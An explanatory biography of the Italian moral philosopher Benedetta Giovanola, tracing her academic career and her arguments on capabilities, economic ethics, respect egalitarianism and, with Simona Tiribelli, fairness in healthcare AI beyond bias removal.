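# Benedetta Giovanola: from moral philosophy and social justice to the ethics of AI

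## Who is Benedetta Giovanola, and what posts has she held?

Benedetta Giovanola is an Italian moral philosopher and full professor at the University of Macerata, a public university in central Italy. She began as a scholar of Nietzsche, then turned to the ethics of economic life and to social justice, and since the late 2010s has worked increasingly on digital technology and artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI ethics cite her mainly for arguing in 2022, with her former doctoral student Simona Tiribelli, that fairness in AI requires more than removing bias.

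AI ethics is the study of what is right and wrong in how people design and use AI systems. Much of it concerns algorithmic decision-making, the use of software, often trained on past data, to make or guide decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which patient a hospital treats first. Giovanola came to such questions from political philosophy, where she had spent years on theories of justice. A theory of justice is an account of what members of a society owe one another, including how they should share out rights, resources and opportunities.

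Most of the public record of Giovanola's career comes from Giovanola herself. The fullest source is her *Curriculum Vitae* in English, as it stood in January 2026. The short biographies on other universities' websites share so much wording that they probably come from one text. Macerata's staff lists and an older CV in Italian allow some checks.

### Education

Giovanola finished school in 1996 at the Liceo Classico Vittorio Emanuele II in Jesi, a town near Ancona, and then studied philosophy at Macerata. She spent eight months of 1998-1999 at the Freie Universität Berlin on an Erasmus exchange. In March 2001 she graduated with a *laurea*, which she translates as an M.A. She received the top mark, 110 out of 110 with honours, and her examiners added the *dignità di stampa*, a formal judgement that a thesis deserves publication. Her thesis was on the idea of measure in Nietzsche's *Daybreak*,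 and she published a book with the same title a year later. Her thesis supervisor, the Macerata philosopher Francesco Totaro, also supervised her doctorate and in 2008 edited a book with her on ethics and economics.

The Province of Ancona paid for her next fellowship, also in 2001, to research a plan for a centre of continuing education at the Loccioni Group, a company in the Marche. Between 2014 and 2018, Loccioni and the regional government put money into two doctoral projects under her supervision, one on knowledge in business and the other on dignity and ageing at work.

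Macerata awarded her the doctorate in April 2005. According to her Italian CV of 2019, the thesis was a critique of the "one-sided" human being in Marx and Nietzsche, and one of its three supervisors was Paul van Tongeren, a Nietzsche scholar at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. She had worked with him there for ten months in 2003-2004 on a Huygens Fellowship, a grant from the Dutch Ministry of Education. During that time she helped teach his course in philosophical ethics and gave a class at Leiden on the individual and the community in Nietzsche. She belonged to the Nijmegen research group on Nietzsche until 2010 and wrote the entry on *Bejahung* (affirmation) for its dictionary of Nietzsche's vocabulary. Tufts University, where she now teaches part of the time, gives the same years for her school diploma and both her degrees.

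### The climb through the Italian ranks

Giovanola has held all her permanent posts at Macerata. The English job titles on her CV only roughly match the Italian ones, so the Italian titles need some explanation.

From April 2005 to March 2008, Giovanola was an *assegnista di ricerca*, a researcher on a fixed-term grant, in the philosophy department. She calls this a research fellowship in English. In April 2008 she moved to the Faculty of Political Sciences as a *ricercatore*, then the lowest permanent rank in an Italian university. New researchers served three years before a commission reviewed their work and confirmed them in the post, and she became *ricercatore confermato* in April 2011. This is why she gives her title for 2008 to 2015 as "Assistant Professor (tenured)".

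There are two ranks of professor above researcher. The *professore associato*, or second tier (*seconda fascia*), is roughly an associate professor, and the *professore ordinario*, or first tier (*prima fascia*), is a full professor. A 2010 law changed how people reach both ranks. It ended permanent posts for new researchers, who now get fixed-term contracts, and created the *Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale*, the national scientific habilitation. A national commission for each field judges candidates' publications and qualifications. Those who pass may compete for posts that universities open at the rank they qualified for, but are not guaranteed one.

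Giovanola became associate professor in October 2015 and obtained the habilitation for full professor on 25 October 2018. The University of Macerata promoted her to full professor in 2021. The exact date of the habilitation comes from Giovanola herself, but she could hardly have been promoted without it. The university's list of teaching staff for the 2025-2028 cycle of its doctoral programme *Politics, Society, Technology* gives her rank as *professore ordinario* (full professor).

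Giovanola describes herself in English as professor of ethics, while the university writes "moral philosophy". The difference is unimportant because the Italian classification of academic subjects has a single field for both.

In 2008 she moved to the faculty that later became the Department of Political Science, Communication and International Relations, where she still teaches, mainly to students of politics and media. The move mattered more for her work than a change of faculty usually does. She has taught Ethics and Economics since 2005 and Globalization and Theories of Justice since 2014. She now lists Digital Media Ethics and Ethics of Digital Technologies for 2015 to 2024, but the corresponding course in her 2019 CV is *Etica dei media* (media ethics), so the word "digital" may well have been added after 2015. Since 2024 she has taught AI Ethics to undergraduates and Ethics of Artificial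 Intelligence and Digital Media to graduates.

Elsewhere in Italy, she has taught business ethics at the Università Cattolica in Milan since 2017, and data and digital ethics at the Università Politecnica delle Marche since 2021. She lists ten doctoral theses under her supervision, the earliest from 2017 and the last due in 2027. One is by Simona Tiribelli, whose University of Macerata page, *Tiribelli Simona*, gives the same title and year, 2021.

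### Visiting posts

Giovanola's longest visiting post has been at Tufts, near Boston. She was a visiting scholar in its philosophy department from September to December 2016, with a research project on social justice. She returned in 2018 as visiting associate professor and has been a regular visiting professor since 2021, the year she was promoted in Macerata. She teaches Media Ethics and Introduction to Philosophy there. Tufts lists her as a visiting professor from 2018 onwards, which agrees with her CV.

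Giovanola taught a module on economic ethics at KU Leuven, in Belgium, in several years between 2006 and 2017. The short biographies list this among her visiting positions, but both CVs put it under Erasmus staff mobility, the European Union scheme that sends lecturers to partner universities for short periods. Her teaching in Beijing was more regular. She was visiting professor at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) from 2012 to 2015 and taught business ethics in the summer semester.

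A 2024 University of Macerata profile also lists MGIMO, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. Giovanola dates her course there, on ethics, justice and conflicts, to 2018-2021. The Tufts biography does not mention Moscow.

### Offices in the university and the profession

Some of these foreign ties were also part of her administrative job. Giovanola was in charge of Macerata's international relations from 2016 to 2022, years the university confirms in its 2024 profile. Her English titles were Deputy Rector and Vice-Rector. In 2019 she gave her Italian title as *delegata del Rettore*, a professor whom the rector puts in charge of one area of policy. She had held the equivalent position in her department from 2013 to 2016.

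In that office, Giovanola was responsible for the university's internationalisation plan of 2019-2021, to which the Italian ministry contributed more than €350,000. She managed cooperation agreements with universities in Europe, North America, Japan, China and Russia, including MGIMO and KU Leuven, and sat on the board of the Confucius Institute that Macerata runs with Beijing Normal University. In 2022, as her term ended, she became deputy dean of her department for what Italian universities call the "third mission", their dealings with society beyond teaching and research. She also took up a Jean Monnet Chair, a fixed-term teaching and research post co-funded by the EU, and a year later she co-founded GAIA, a university company for AI ethics.

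Outside Macerata, her longest service has been to the Italian Society of Moral Philosophy (SIFM). The society is young; its founder, Giuseppe Cantillo, was its first president from 2010 to 2013, according to Donise and Mordacci's tribute, *Grazie. Per Giuseppe Cantillo (1940-2023)*. Giovanola joined the steering committee in 2013, served as treasurer, and organised the 2017 annual conference in Rome. She was vice-president from 2022 to 2025. Mario De Caro, a philosopher at Roma Tre University and her frequent co-author, was president for at least part of that time.

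Giovanola no longer holds the vice-presidency, although two undated biographies, University of Vigo's *Benedetta Giovanola* and University of Turin's *Benedetta Giovanola*, still list her in office. Both are old, and credit her with seven books and more than 150 articles. University of Macerata's *Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026*, a profile for researchers looking for a supervisor, lists nine books and more than 200 publications and describes her as "past vice-president". The Tufts page also lists her as a past vice-president, but it may also be out of date, since in November 2025 it still listed her as holder of the Jean Monnet Chair, which Macerata puts in the past tense.

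Giovanola has also held two influential appointments in Italian philosophy. Since 2023 she has sat on the national commission that judges candidates for the habilitation in moral philosophy, which she passed herself five years earlier. From 2021 to 2023 she belonged to a committee of ANVUR, the national agency that evaluates universities and research. The committee rates philosophy journals and decides which ones belong in the top class, and articles in those journals count towards the habilitation. The only source for both appointments is her CV.

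Her newest post is vice-president of the Society for the Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence (SEPAI), for scholars and professionals who study the ethical and political implications of AI. Roma Tre University's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* announced its inaugural conference for 4 and 5 December 2025, with more than 100 speakers, directed by De Caro and the philosopher Andrea Lavazza. Giovanola lists a talk there on generative AI and morality. Since 2022 she has also been a member of the Global AI Ethics Consortium, a network that the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich promotes. IEAI lists her Macerata department and the Tufts philosophy department in a single member entry, which matches her two affiliations.

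### Present posts

At Macerata, Giovanola now also directs the doctoral programme Politics, Society, Technology. According to the course description, University of Macerata's *Politics, Society, Technology*, the programme aims to train researchers who can analyse how technologies, political transformations and social change are related, and it combines the social sciences and humanities with technical expertise. The description also lists the board for the 2026-2029 cycle, which has 23 members from Macerata and seven from institutions abroad. They include Tiribelli and Emanuele Frontoni, a computer engineer who has written many papers with both Giovanola and Tiribelli.

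The table gives the academic posts and offices that Giovanola held at the latest date for which there is a source.

| Post | Source | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Full professor of moral philosophy, University of Macerata | University of Macerata, supervisor profile | January 2026 |
| Coordinator of the doctoral programme Politics, Society, Technology | University of Macerata, board for 2026-2029 | May 2026 |
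| Regular visiting professor of philosophy, Tufts University | University of Macerata, supervisor profile | January 2026 |
| Deputy dean for third mission and social impact, in her department at Macerata | Giovanola, CV | January 2026 |
| Member of the national habilitation commission for moral philosophy | Giovanola, CV | January 2026 |
| Vice-president of SEPAI | University of Macerata, supervisor profile | January 2026 |

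## What did she argue about economics and justice before AI?

Giovanola's first two books were on the history of philosophy, and each gave her an idea that she later applied to economics. *Nietzsche e l'Aurora della misura* (2002), based on her degree thesis, is about measure, the old ideal of keeping within a limit. Her 2004 chapter "Will to Power as Will to Measure" also links Nietzsche with measure, though most readers associate him with excess. In *Critica dell'uomo unilaterale* (2007), on the subject of her doctorate, she finds in Marx and Nietzsche the notion of human richness, which means the many-sided development of a person rather than wealth alone. That year she also published an article comparing Nietzsche's idea of power with the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea of capability. By then capabilities had become her main subject.

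### Capabilities and human richness

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen first set out the capability approach in the 1980s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, and Nussbaum developed her own version. Both judge well-being by what people are able to do and be. Sen uses the term "functioning" for something a person actually does or is. Leßmann gives examples from Sen that range from being adequately nourished to taking part in the life of the community. A capability is the real freedom to achieve such things. A person who fasts eats as little as a person who has no food, but could have eaten. Income is a poor guide to this freedom, because people need different amounts of money to achieve the same things. A wheelchair user, for example, may have to pay for a taxi where someone else walks.

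Giovanola asked what idea of the person the approach rests on. Her article "Personhood and Human Richness" appeared in the *Review of Social Economy* in 2005 and won the Helen Potter Award for the best article in that journal. One problem it discusses is adaptive preferences. People living in bad conditions often learn to want little, and may then say they are content. If their preferences are a bad guide to what is good for them, someone else has to define it, and it is unclear how much their own choice still counts. Giovanola suggests that adaptation is part of a longer process in which people form themselves, so their current preferences don't determine who they could become.

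In *Re-Thinking the Anthropological and Ethical Foundation of Economics and Business*, Giovanola (2009) takes the idea of human richness from Marx's manuscripts of 1844. Marx complained that political economists think of wealth and poverty only in terms of possessions. He described instead the "rich human being", who needs many sides of life and other people. Translators usually render the German *Reichtum* as "wealth", but Giovanola prefers "richness", to distinguish it from money.

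She finds three features in the idea. First, a person has many capabilities and aspirations, so a theory that reduces people to one function, such as maximising utility, leaves out most of these. Second, people are relational, in that their ties to others change who they are. Third, a person's identity is never finished. Giovanola thinks all three features were already implicit in Sen's and Nussbaum's work. She therefore adds an account of the person underlying the capability approach, but nothing new for economists to measure.

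### Against *homo oeconomicus*

*Homo economicus* is the agent in standard economic models, who pursues only self-interest and foresees the consequences of every choice. Giovanola uses Sen's distinction between weak and strong ideas of economic rationality. The weak idea requires only that preferences be complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The strong idea adds perfect knowledge and the pursuit of self-interest.

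She draws most of her case against the strong idea from others. Herbert Simon showed that people decide with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in experiments that choices regularly depart from the theory. Sen argued that people also act from commitment, for instance when they keep a promise to their own disadvantage, and called an agent without it a "rational fool".

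She also argues, more philosophically, that economics cannot be neutral about values. Economists often say that they take preferences as they find them, but treating all preferences as equally good, and their satisfaction as good for people, is already an ethical position, a form of subjectivism. This is a fair point, but her next step, from there to the selfish agent, is weaker. An unselfish person's preferences can be complete and transitive, and an economist can model a donor to charity as easily as a miser. Her criticism does work against the strong idea of rationality, which behavioural economists had been attacking for thirty years.

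In her 2012 book, *Oltre l'homo oeconomicus. Lineamenti di etica economica*, Giovanola argues against economists who regard their field as exempt from ethics, and holds that ethics and economics have a common nature. In *Homo œconomicus Reconsidered* (2015), she criticises the *homo oeconomicus* model and offers human richness as the basis of a new one.

Giovanola also draws on Aristotle, who regarded wealth as a set of tools for living well and thought that acquiring it becomes unnatural once people pursue it for its own sake. She finds an "ideal of self-moderation" in this view, which is close to the measure she had looked for in Nietzsche.

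For business, she concludes that a firm should enlarge its employees' capabilities, encourage genuine relations among them, and let them grow through their work. She blames irresponsible companies for leaving people so insecure that they cannot plan ahead, even in their private lives. But the 2009 article describes no firm that has met her standard, and does not explain what a manager should do when an employee's growth costs more than it brings in. She relies on the American philosopher Robert Solomon's view that self-interest and the good of the larger community do not ultimately conflict, but gives too little argument for it to satisfy readers who doubt it.

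### Does human richness favour one kind of life?

An obvious worry is that human richness looks like a perfectionist ideal. Perfectionists hold that a good life consists in developing the capacities that make us human, though they disagree about which ones. In *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Gilabert contrasts Thomas Hurka, who includes physical capacities as well as reason, with T. H. Green, who concentrated on moral agency. Many liberals reject perfectionism as a basis for politics because they think the state should not take sides when citizens disagree about the good life. Some one-sided lives also seem perfectly good, such as those of a hermit or a mathematician who cares about little besides mathematics.

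Giovanola's partial reply is that capabilities are universal but people develop them in personal ways, and that there is "neither a fixed nor a firm form of the self". She also cites with approval Sen's refusal to draw up a final list of capabilities, a task he would leave to public debate. So her idea of human richness doesn't require any particular career, faith or family. But a hermit would still fall short of it, because she also holds that people fully realise themselves only through relations with others.

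She could say that society owes people only the opportunity for a rich life, which a hermit may decline. That would fit Sen's emphasis on freedom, but her aims go further, since she wants business to contribute to "human fulfillment and a good life". In a footnote she acknowledges a tension between the liberalism of the capability approach and the ideas it takes from Aristotle, and refers readers to an article she published in 2007. Judging by the 2009 text, her idea of human richness does, up to a point, favour a varied and sociable life over a narrow and solitary one.

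### From economics to justice

Her chapter "Economia e giustizia", in *Etica dell'economia*, edited by Biasini and Vigna (2016), connects the two halves of her early work. She asks whether social justice is one of the aims of an economy. She argues that even people who say no must admit that economic life creates and destroys opportunities, and so helps or hinders justice. She gives justice priority over efficiency, arguing that every person has a dignity that no gain in total welfare can outweigh.

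John Rawls proposed that a just society should fairly distribute "primary goods" such as rights and income. Sen and Nussbaum proposed capabilities, and Ronald Dworkin proposed resources. Giovanola stresses that all three proposals aim at fair opportunities and leave people free to end up with different results. She does not argue for capabilities here, although she had been writing about them for more than a decade. She also says that unjust inequalities persist partly because of habits and social norms, which institutions alone cannot change.

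Giovanola's theory starts from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties. His second, which has two parts, sets the conditions under which social and economic inequalities are acceptable.

Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, have the same prospects whatever their social background. Open competition is not enough to ensure this. If a university admits students by an honest exam, but rich children pass far more often than equally gifted poor ones because they went to better schools, opportunity is still unfair.

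The difference principle requires that inequalities benefit the worst off. Suppose a society of two equally large groups can choose among three economies. The first gives both groups an income of 10, the second gives them 14 and 30, and the third gives them 12 and 60. Someone who wanted strict equality would choose the first, and someone who wanted the highest total income would choose the third. Someone who followed the difference principle would choose the second, because the poorer group has the most there.

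Rawls's principle also avoids the objection that equality means levelling down, because it never requires a loss that helps no one. In her chapter for *Questioni di giustizia*, edited by Neri (2019), Giovanola gives the standard example of levelling down: nobody thinks it would be good to blind the sighted to make them equal to the blind.

### Fair shares and equal standing

Philosophers after Rawls disagreed about what equality is for. Luck egalitarians think inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck, such as a disability from birth, and acceptable when they come from people's own choices. On this view, justice mainly means compensating people for bad luck. Relational egalitarians think the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, without domination or contempt. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known case for this in *What Is the Point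 of Equality?* (1999). She objected that luck egalitarians abandon people who have chosen badly, and insult those they do help by paying them for being inferior.

Giovanola (2018), in *Giustizia sociale. Eguaglianza e rispetto nelle società diseguali*, examines both positions and proposes a third, based on respect. She calls it respect egalitarianism, a name she still used for talks in 2023 and 2024. In her summary in Neri's volume, she agrees with Anderson and her ally Samuel Scheffler that discrimination and domination can survive a fair distribution. But she thinks they either neglect distribution or value it only for its effects on social equality. In her view, justice has both a distributive and a socio-relational dimension, and a theory that reduces one to the other is incomplete.

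A school canteen shows what she means. The school gives free lunches to children from poor families. Every child gets the same meal and nobody goes hungry, so the distribution of food is fair. But the children with free lunches have to queue at a separate counter and show a yellow card. Within a month everyone knows who they are, and some of the others refuse to sit with them. Giving every child the same card would help these children and cost almost nothing, whereas extra food would not help them.

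Giovanola would say that this distribution has an "expressive" side. The way people hand things out shows what they think of the recipients, and they can follow every rule and still show carelessness or hostility. The opposite failure can also happen. If a school had a single queue and friendly staff but no free lunches, poor children would be treated with courtesy but stay hungry.

Anderson could accept both halves of the example. A hungry child can hardly take part in school life as an equal, she might say, so concern for equal standing already requires the free lunch. To disagree, Giovanola must hold that the hunger is also unjust for a reason unrelated to standing. In *Giustizia sociale* (2023), an eight-page open-access article in *Filosofia morale*, she argues that fair shares and equal relations each follow from the equal moral worth of persons. She finds support in Rawls, who thought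 that the social bases of self-respect were the most important primary good and described society as a "social union of social unions". She admits that she goes beyond Rawls in saying that the two dimensions complete each other. The claim is plausible, but the article offers no case in which she and Anderson would recommend different things.

### Two kinds of respect

This theory relies mainly on respect, and Giovanola uses two kinds of it. The first is recognition respect, which the American philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished from appraisal respect in 1977. Showing someone recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that they are a person. Everyone has an equal claim to it. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, so some people earn more of it than others.

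The second kind is respect for particular individuals, which Giovanola draws from Robert Noggle's *Kantian Respect and Particular Persons* (1999). If we respect people only as rational agents, we respect something they all share and overlook the particular person, whom Noggle wanted respect to include. For Giovanola, this respect extends to the relationships and commitments that matter to someone, and to what the English philosopher Bernard Williams called ground projects, the ones that give a life its meaning. A Muslim child in the canteen who gets the same pork stew as everyone else is treated equally, but nobody has considered who the child is.

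In the article, equal respect for persons supports both fair distribution and relations of equality. Respect for particular individuals supports civic friendship and solidarity, which are ties among citizens who know that their values differ. Giovanola and Tiribelli (2023), in *Giustizia sociale e progresso morale*, divide these roles slightly differently, basing the socio-relational dimension on both kinds of respect. By then they had already applied both kinds to algorithmic decision-making.

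In her earlier chapter in Neri's volume, Giovanola called the second kind of respect "unequal respect" and divided it into esteem and belonging. Esteem allows a firm to give more responsibility to people who do better work, provided everyone had a fair opportunity. Belonging is the respect people have for the groups they choose to join. In the *Filosofia morale* article, she mentions esteem only in a footnote. She does not explain the change, but it improves the theory. People can lose esteem, and many never get much of it, so it is a poor basis for anything owed to everyone as a matter of justice.

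### Carter's objection

The hardest challenge to respect for particular individuals comes from Ian Carter, a political philosopher in Pavia. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Carter took up the old puzzle of why we should treat people as equals when the abilities that make someone a moral agent, such as reasoning and self-control, come in degrees. He answered that anyone above a minimum level has a claim to "opacity respect", which means that others should treat that person as opaque and refuse to measure how much of these abilities he or she has. This duty falls above all on the state in its dealings with citizens. Carter concluded that several popular theories of equality fail because officials would have to make such measurements to apply them. The capability approach is vulnerable to this objection, since what people can do depends partly on their personal abilities.

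Respect for particular individuals seems to require institutions to consider things about people that Carter says they should not consider. In her 2019 chapter, Giovanola says that political, social and economic institutions must respect people by both criteria, the equal and the unequal. She therefore can't resolve the apparent conflict by limiting the state to equal respect and leaving respect for particular individuals to citizens, who may know each other as well as they like. That answer would, however, suit her emphasis on civic friendship in 2023.

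A better answer is that commitments differ from abilities. The school can ask about diet on its enrolment form, believe what the parents write, and serve the child a different lunch. Carter forbids only judging people's powers of reasoning or self-control, and the school does not need to do that. Esteem is harder to defend this way because it consists in judging people, which is another reason to prefer the later version of the theory.

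Giovanola does not give this answer. Neither the 2019 chapter nor the *Filosofia morale* article mentions opacity respect, although the chapter cites an earlier volume by Carter and colleagues as an overview of equal respect. She spoke about her theory in Pavia in 2017 and 2018, so she may well have heard the objection. The objection matters most where an institution cannot take people's word. An office that pays disability benefits has to find out what applicants can and cannot do, and the more closely it attends to their particular circumstances, the more it has to pry into their lives.

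## How did she come to AI, and what did she and Tiribelli argue about fairness?

Giovanola came to AI through media ethics and her work on social justice, and the best date for that shift is 2018. She had taught media ethics since 2015, but none of the grants she lists from before 2018 was for research on digital technology. In 2018, the year of her book *Giustizia sociale*, the University of Macerata gave her €3,700 to travel to Tufts for a project called "Social Justice and Digital Technologies". DATASCALE, a €10,000 university project on how law and ethics could guide the design of algorithms for smart cities, followed in 2019. That year she also gave a talk in Eindhoven with Simona Tiribelli, then her doctoral student. In 2020 the Marche region began to fund her research on ethics and AI in health, the field in which she and Tiribelli later worked out their view of fairness in most detail.

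Her article "Justice, Emotions, Socially Disruptive Technologies" appeared online in 2021. Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, describe it as a study of how technology affects social relations, personal relationships, and people's agency and sense of justice. Rawls used "sense of justice" to mean a settled wish to act as justice requires. The article's subject follows from the theory in her book. If justice depends partly on whether people regard one another as equals, a technology that changes how they meet and what they feel about each other can make a society less just without taking money or opportunities from anyone.

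Tiribelli wrote her thesis on moral freedom and algorithms, and in 2023 published a book on moral freedom and AI. She also spent time at the MIT Media Lab on a Fulbright, according to Argumenta's profile *Simona Tiribelli*. By June 2023 she was an assistant professor in Giovanola's department at Macerata. She also directed AI ethics at the Institute for Technology and Global Health, an American research body that grew out of an MIT-founded charity. The theory of respect in their joint papers is recognisably Giovanola's, but Tiribelli had worked on algorithms for longer.

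### The case against equating fairness with the absence of bias

*Beyond Bias and Discrimination*, published in the journal *AI & Society* in May 2022, is about machine learning in healthcare, which finds patterns in patients' data and uses them to make predictions. Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that researchers in this field equate fairness with non-discrimination, and non-discrimination with the absence of bias. On that view, removing the biases is enough to make a system fair.

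Their main example of bias is a program that thousands of American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used past medical spending to estimate need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the program ranked them below white patients who were less sick.

Following a 2018 article by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues, they sort such biases by whether they arise in the model's design, its training data, clinicians' use of it, or patients' dealings with it. Watson for Oncology, for example, did worse for Chinese patients because its makers had trained it mainly on Western data. Clinicians who see many false alarms about one group may start to ignore them all. Patients who expect a system to be biased against them may withhold information, which leaves the system with even less information about them.

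Rajkomar's list also includes "agency bias", which arises when the groups at risk have no say in how a system is built or judged. This concerns people's standing, so research in the field focused slightly less on distribution than Giovanola and Tiribelli suggest.

They next object to parity measures, which test whether a system treats groups alike. Rajkomar and colleagues offer three options: equal outcomes for patients, equal accuracy, and equal allocation of resources. These can conflict. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients, and more people in the first group need extra care. In each group, the hospital's program finds three quarters of the patients who need it and wrongly selects one in ten of the others.

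| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need extra care | 40 | 20 |
| Rightly selected | 30 | 15 |
| Wrongly selected | 6 | 8 |
| Total selected | 36 | 23 |
| Share of those selected who need care | 83% | 65% |

The program makes both kinds of error at the same rate in each group, so it is fair by those measures. But the groups get different numbers of places, and a doctor has more reason to trust a selection from the first group. If the hospital gave each group 30 places instead, at least ten people in the first group would go without care they need, while at least ten places in the second would go to people who don't need them. Adjusting the program can't satisfy every measure unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same needs.

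Developers also try to make systems neutral by deleting race or sex from the data. Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that this can make medicine worse, since some drugs work differently in women and men. It can also hide discrimination, because an auditor needs to know patients' race to find out whether a program is failing Black patients. They are right, but they confuse two methods when they describe parity models as leaving out such attributes. A developer must record people's race to equalise error rates between racial groups. Their objection to deletion therefore does not apply to parity measures, which have the separate problem of conflicting with one another.

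Giovanola and Tiribelli use smoking as an example of a neutral fact with unfair effects. An American health insurer uses a program that has data on who smokes but not on race or sex. The program predicts that a smoker will run up higher costs through her own choice and is less likely to recover if she falls ill. She may then pay more for insurance or be put at the bottom of the waiting list for a subsidised programme. But smoking is most common among people in hard social and economic conditions, who already struggle to get treatment, so the program makes their position worse.

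Someone who equates fairness with the absence of bias could accept all this. Giovanola and Tiribelli describe "bias by proxy", in which a harmless-looking fact stands in for a sensitive one, as smoking does here for poverty. An auditor who compared rich and poor applicants would detect it. Anderson's objection to luck egalitarians gives a stronger reason to go beyond bias. Even if smoking were equally common in every class, it would be harsh to abandon people who fall ill through their own choices, and no comparison between groups would reveal that harshness.

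### Three requirements

Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that discrimination is wrong because it denies someone's equal standing as a person. In their view, fairness requires non-discrimination, but also fair equality of opportunity, the difference principle, and the right to justification. They base these three further requirements on equal respect for persons and respect for particular individuals. They take the first two from Rawls and the third from the German political philosopher Rainer Forst. The right to justification means that people are owed reasons they can assess for the relations and rules they live under.

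Computer scientists use the term "equal opportunity" much more narrowly, to mean that a program finds the same share of qualified people in every group, as the program in the table does. Rawls's principle concerns real chances, including whether people can use what they are offered. For example, a patient may be offered a place in a clinic across town but be unable to get there. So Giovanola and Tiribelli want hospitals to build "compensatory tools", meaning extra support for people whose circumstances put them at a disadvantage, and to use data on age, sex and race to work out who may need it.

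They illustrate the risk with an older patient who wants to join a health programme that takes applications only online. She may need help with the form, or she may be good with computers and resent a system that classes her as vulnerable because of her age. In either case, the system fails to treat her as the particular individual she is. They argue that the system should tell patients how it has classified them and give extra support only to those who explicitly request it.

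The right to justification goes further, allowing a patient to ask what information a system used and which correlations led to her profile, and to contest the result. Giovanola and Tiribelli do not demand full transparency, which they consider often unnecessary, and they want designers to respect companies' intellectual property. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports a similar position among critics of mandatory explanation, who hold that justice in healthcare has always required good reasons and a chance to challenge decisions, but never a full account of how medical tools work.

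Giovanola and Tiribelli give two reasons for this right. It would reduce the power that the makers and users of a system have over patients who don't know how it evaluates them. It would also counter epistemic injustice, the English philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, for example by giving their word too little weight. They ask policymakers to support patients who contest a decision, and to prohibit a system when a person's request for justification cannot be met.

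### A different list in the other 2022 paper

In *Weapons of moral construction?* (2022), Giovanola and Tiribelli make a similar argument about algorithmic decision-making in general. The paper appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in January, four months before the healthcare paper. They followed it with a shorter Italian version, *Equità e decisioni algoritmiche* (2022), in the journal *Teoria*.

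*Weapons* also has three requirements, but it has "fair equality of relationship" in place of the difference principle. Two of its requirements therefore concern how people relate to each other, compared with one in the healthcare paper, where the other two concern distribution. None of the requirements in *Weapons* gives priority to the worst off.

They probably did not change their minds between the two papers, because the journal received the healthcare manuscript in August 2021, months before *Weapons* appeared. The subject may explain the difference, since hospitals constantly have to share out scarce places and staff. But in both papers they claim to define fairness as an ethical value, and such a definition should not vary with the application. They cite *Weapons* in a footnote to the healthcare paper but do not mention the difference. It seems they could accept all four requirements,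 which would fit Giovanola's view that justice needs both dimensions.

A correction to *Weapons* in the journal's 2024 volume does not affect this. In it, Giovanola and Tiribelli (2023) made the article open access, with a new licence and copyright line, and acknowledged funding from Macerata.

### Could a hospital use it?

The healthcare paper is conceptual and reports no trial. It proposes no measure by which a hospital could tell whether its software meets the three requirements, and leaves the methods to future research. The lack of a measure matters most for the difference principle. Rawls meant the principle for the main institutions of a society, and he identified the worst off by criteria such as income and wealth. A hospital has to compare a poor patient who is slightly ill with a rich one who may die. Giovanola and Tiribelli do not say which of these patients is worse off, though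 a programmer would have to know this to apply the principle.

Their proposal also needs a lot of sensitive data. They want researchers to extend the list of attributes to health issues such as mental illness, so that systems can recognise more kinds of disadvantage. But the insurer that penalises the smoker could just as easily misuse a record of her depression. They suggest interviews that the system cannot use for profiling. This would help, but they say little about who would hold the rest of the data or what else the holder could do with it.

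The explicit request is meant to protect patients from unwanted labels, but an older patient who cannot get through an online form cannot use it to ask for help with the form. People in the worst position are also often the least likely to ask. Perhaps for this reason, Giovanola and Tiribelli add that the system may offer support when a patient asks for it or when the system itself has "properly recognised" the need. This helps patients who don't ask, but it removes most of the protection from labels, since the system can again decide that a woman of eighty needs help. It would be simpler to offer every applicant help, by telephone as well as online. The hospital would then not need to guess who is vulnerable or collect anyone's age for that purpose.

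### When should a system be banned?

The Italian political philosopher Daniela Tafani rejects this way of discussing AI. In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022), she argues that talk of algorithmic fairness turns justice into a technical matter for engineers, which benefits technology companies that want to avoid regulation. Machine learning sorts people by whatever regularities it finds. A lender's program might charge a man more because he buys the same beer as people who failed to repay their loans. She says removing particular biases cannot fix this, because such systems work by sorting people into groups. She concludes that nobody should use them for decisions with legal, financial or social consequences.

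Tafani does not name Giovanola and Tiribelli, and much of her criticism does not apply to them. Like her, they deny that engineers can settle what fairness is, and the healthcare paper acknowledges funding from their university and the EU, not from industry. Part of her case depends on what AI could not do in 2022, such as understand language, and that part is less convincing now. Her objection to judging people by group regularities does not depend on those limits.

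In practice, Tafani would rule out a whole class of systems in advance, whereas Giovanola and Tiribelli would prohibit only those that cannot justify their results. The size of this disagreement depends on what counts as a justification. At one point Giovanola and Tiribelli treat the correlations behind a profile as the reasons a patient is owed. By that standard, an insurer would only have to tell the smoker that smokers cost more. She would understand the decision, but it would still be the one they object to. Forst's principle is more demanding because it requires reasons that hold for everyone affected. If systems had to meet that standard, a great many would fail, and Giovanola and Tiribelli's position would come close to Tafani's.

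Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, draw the distinction the healthcare paper needs between transparency, which is openness about how an algorithm works, and justifiability, which is the algorithm's ability to help people understand why a decision is correct. They argue that justifiability does more to make decisions fair and help people contest them. An insurer that reported only its correlations would not meet their standard.

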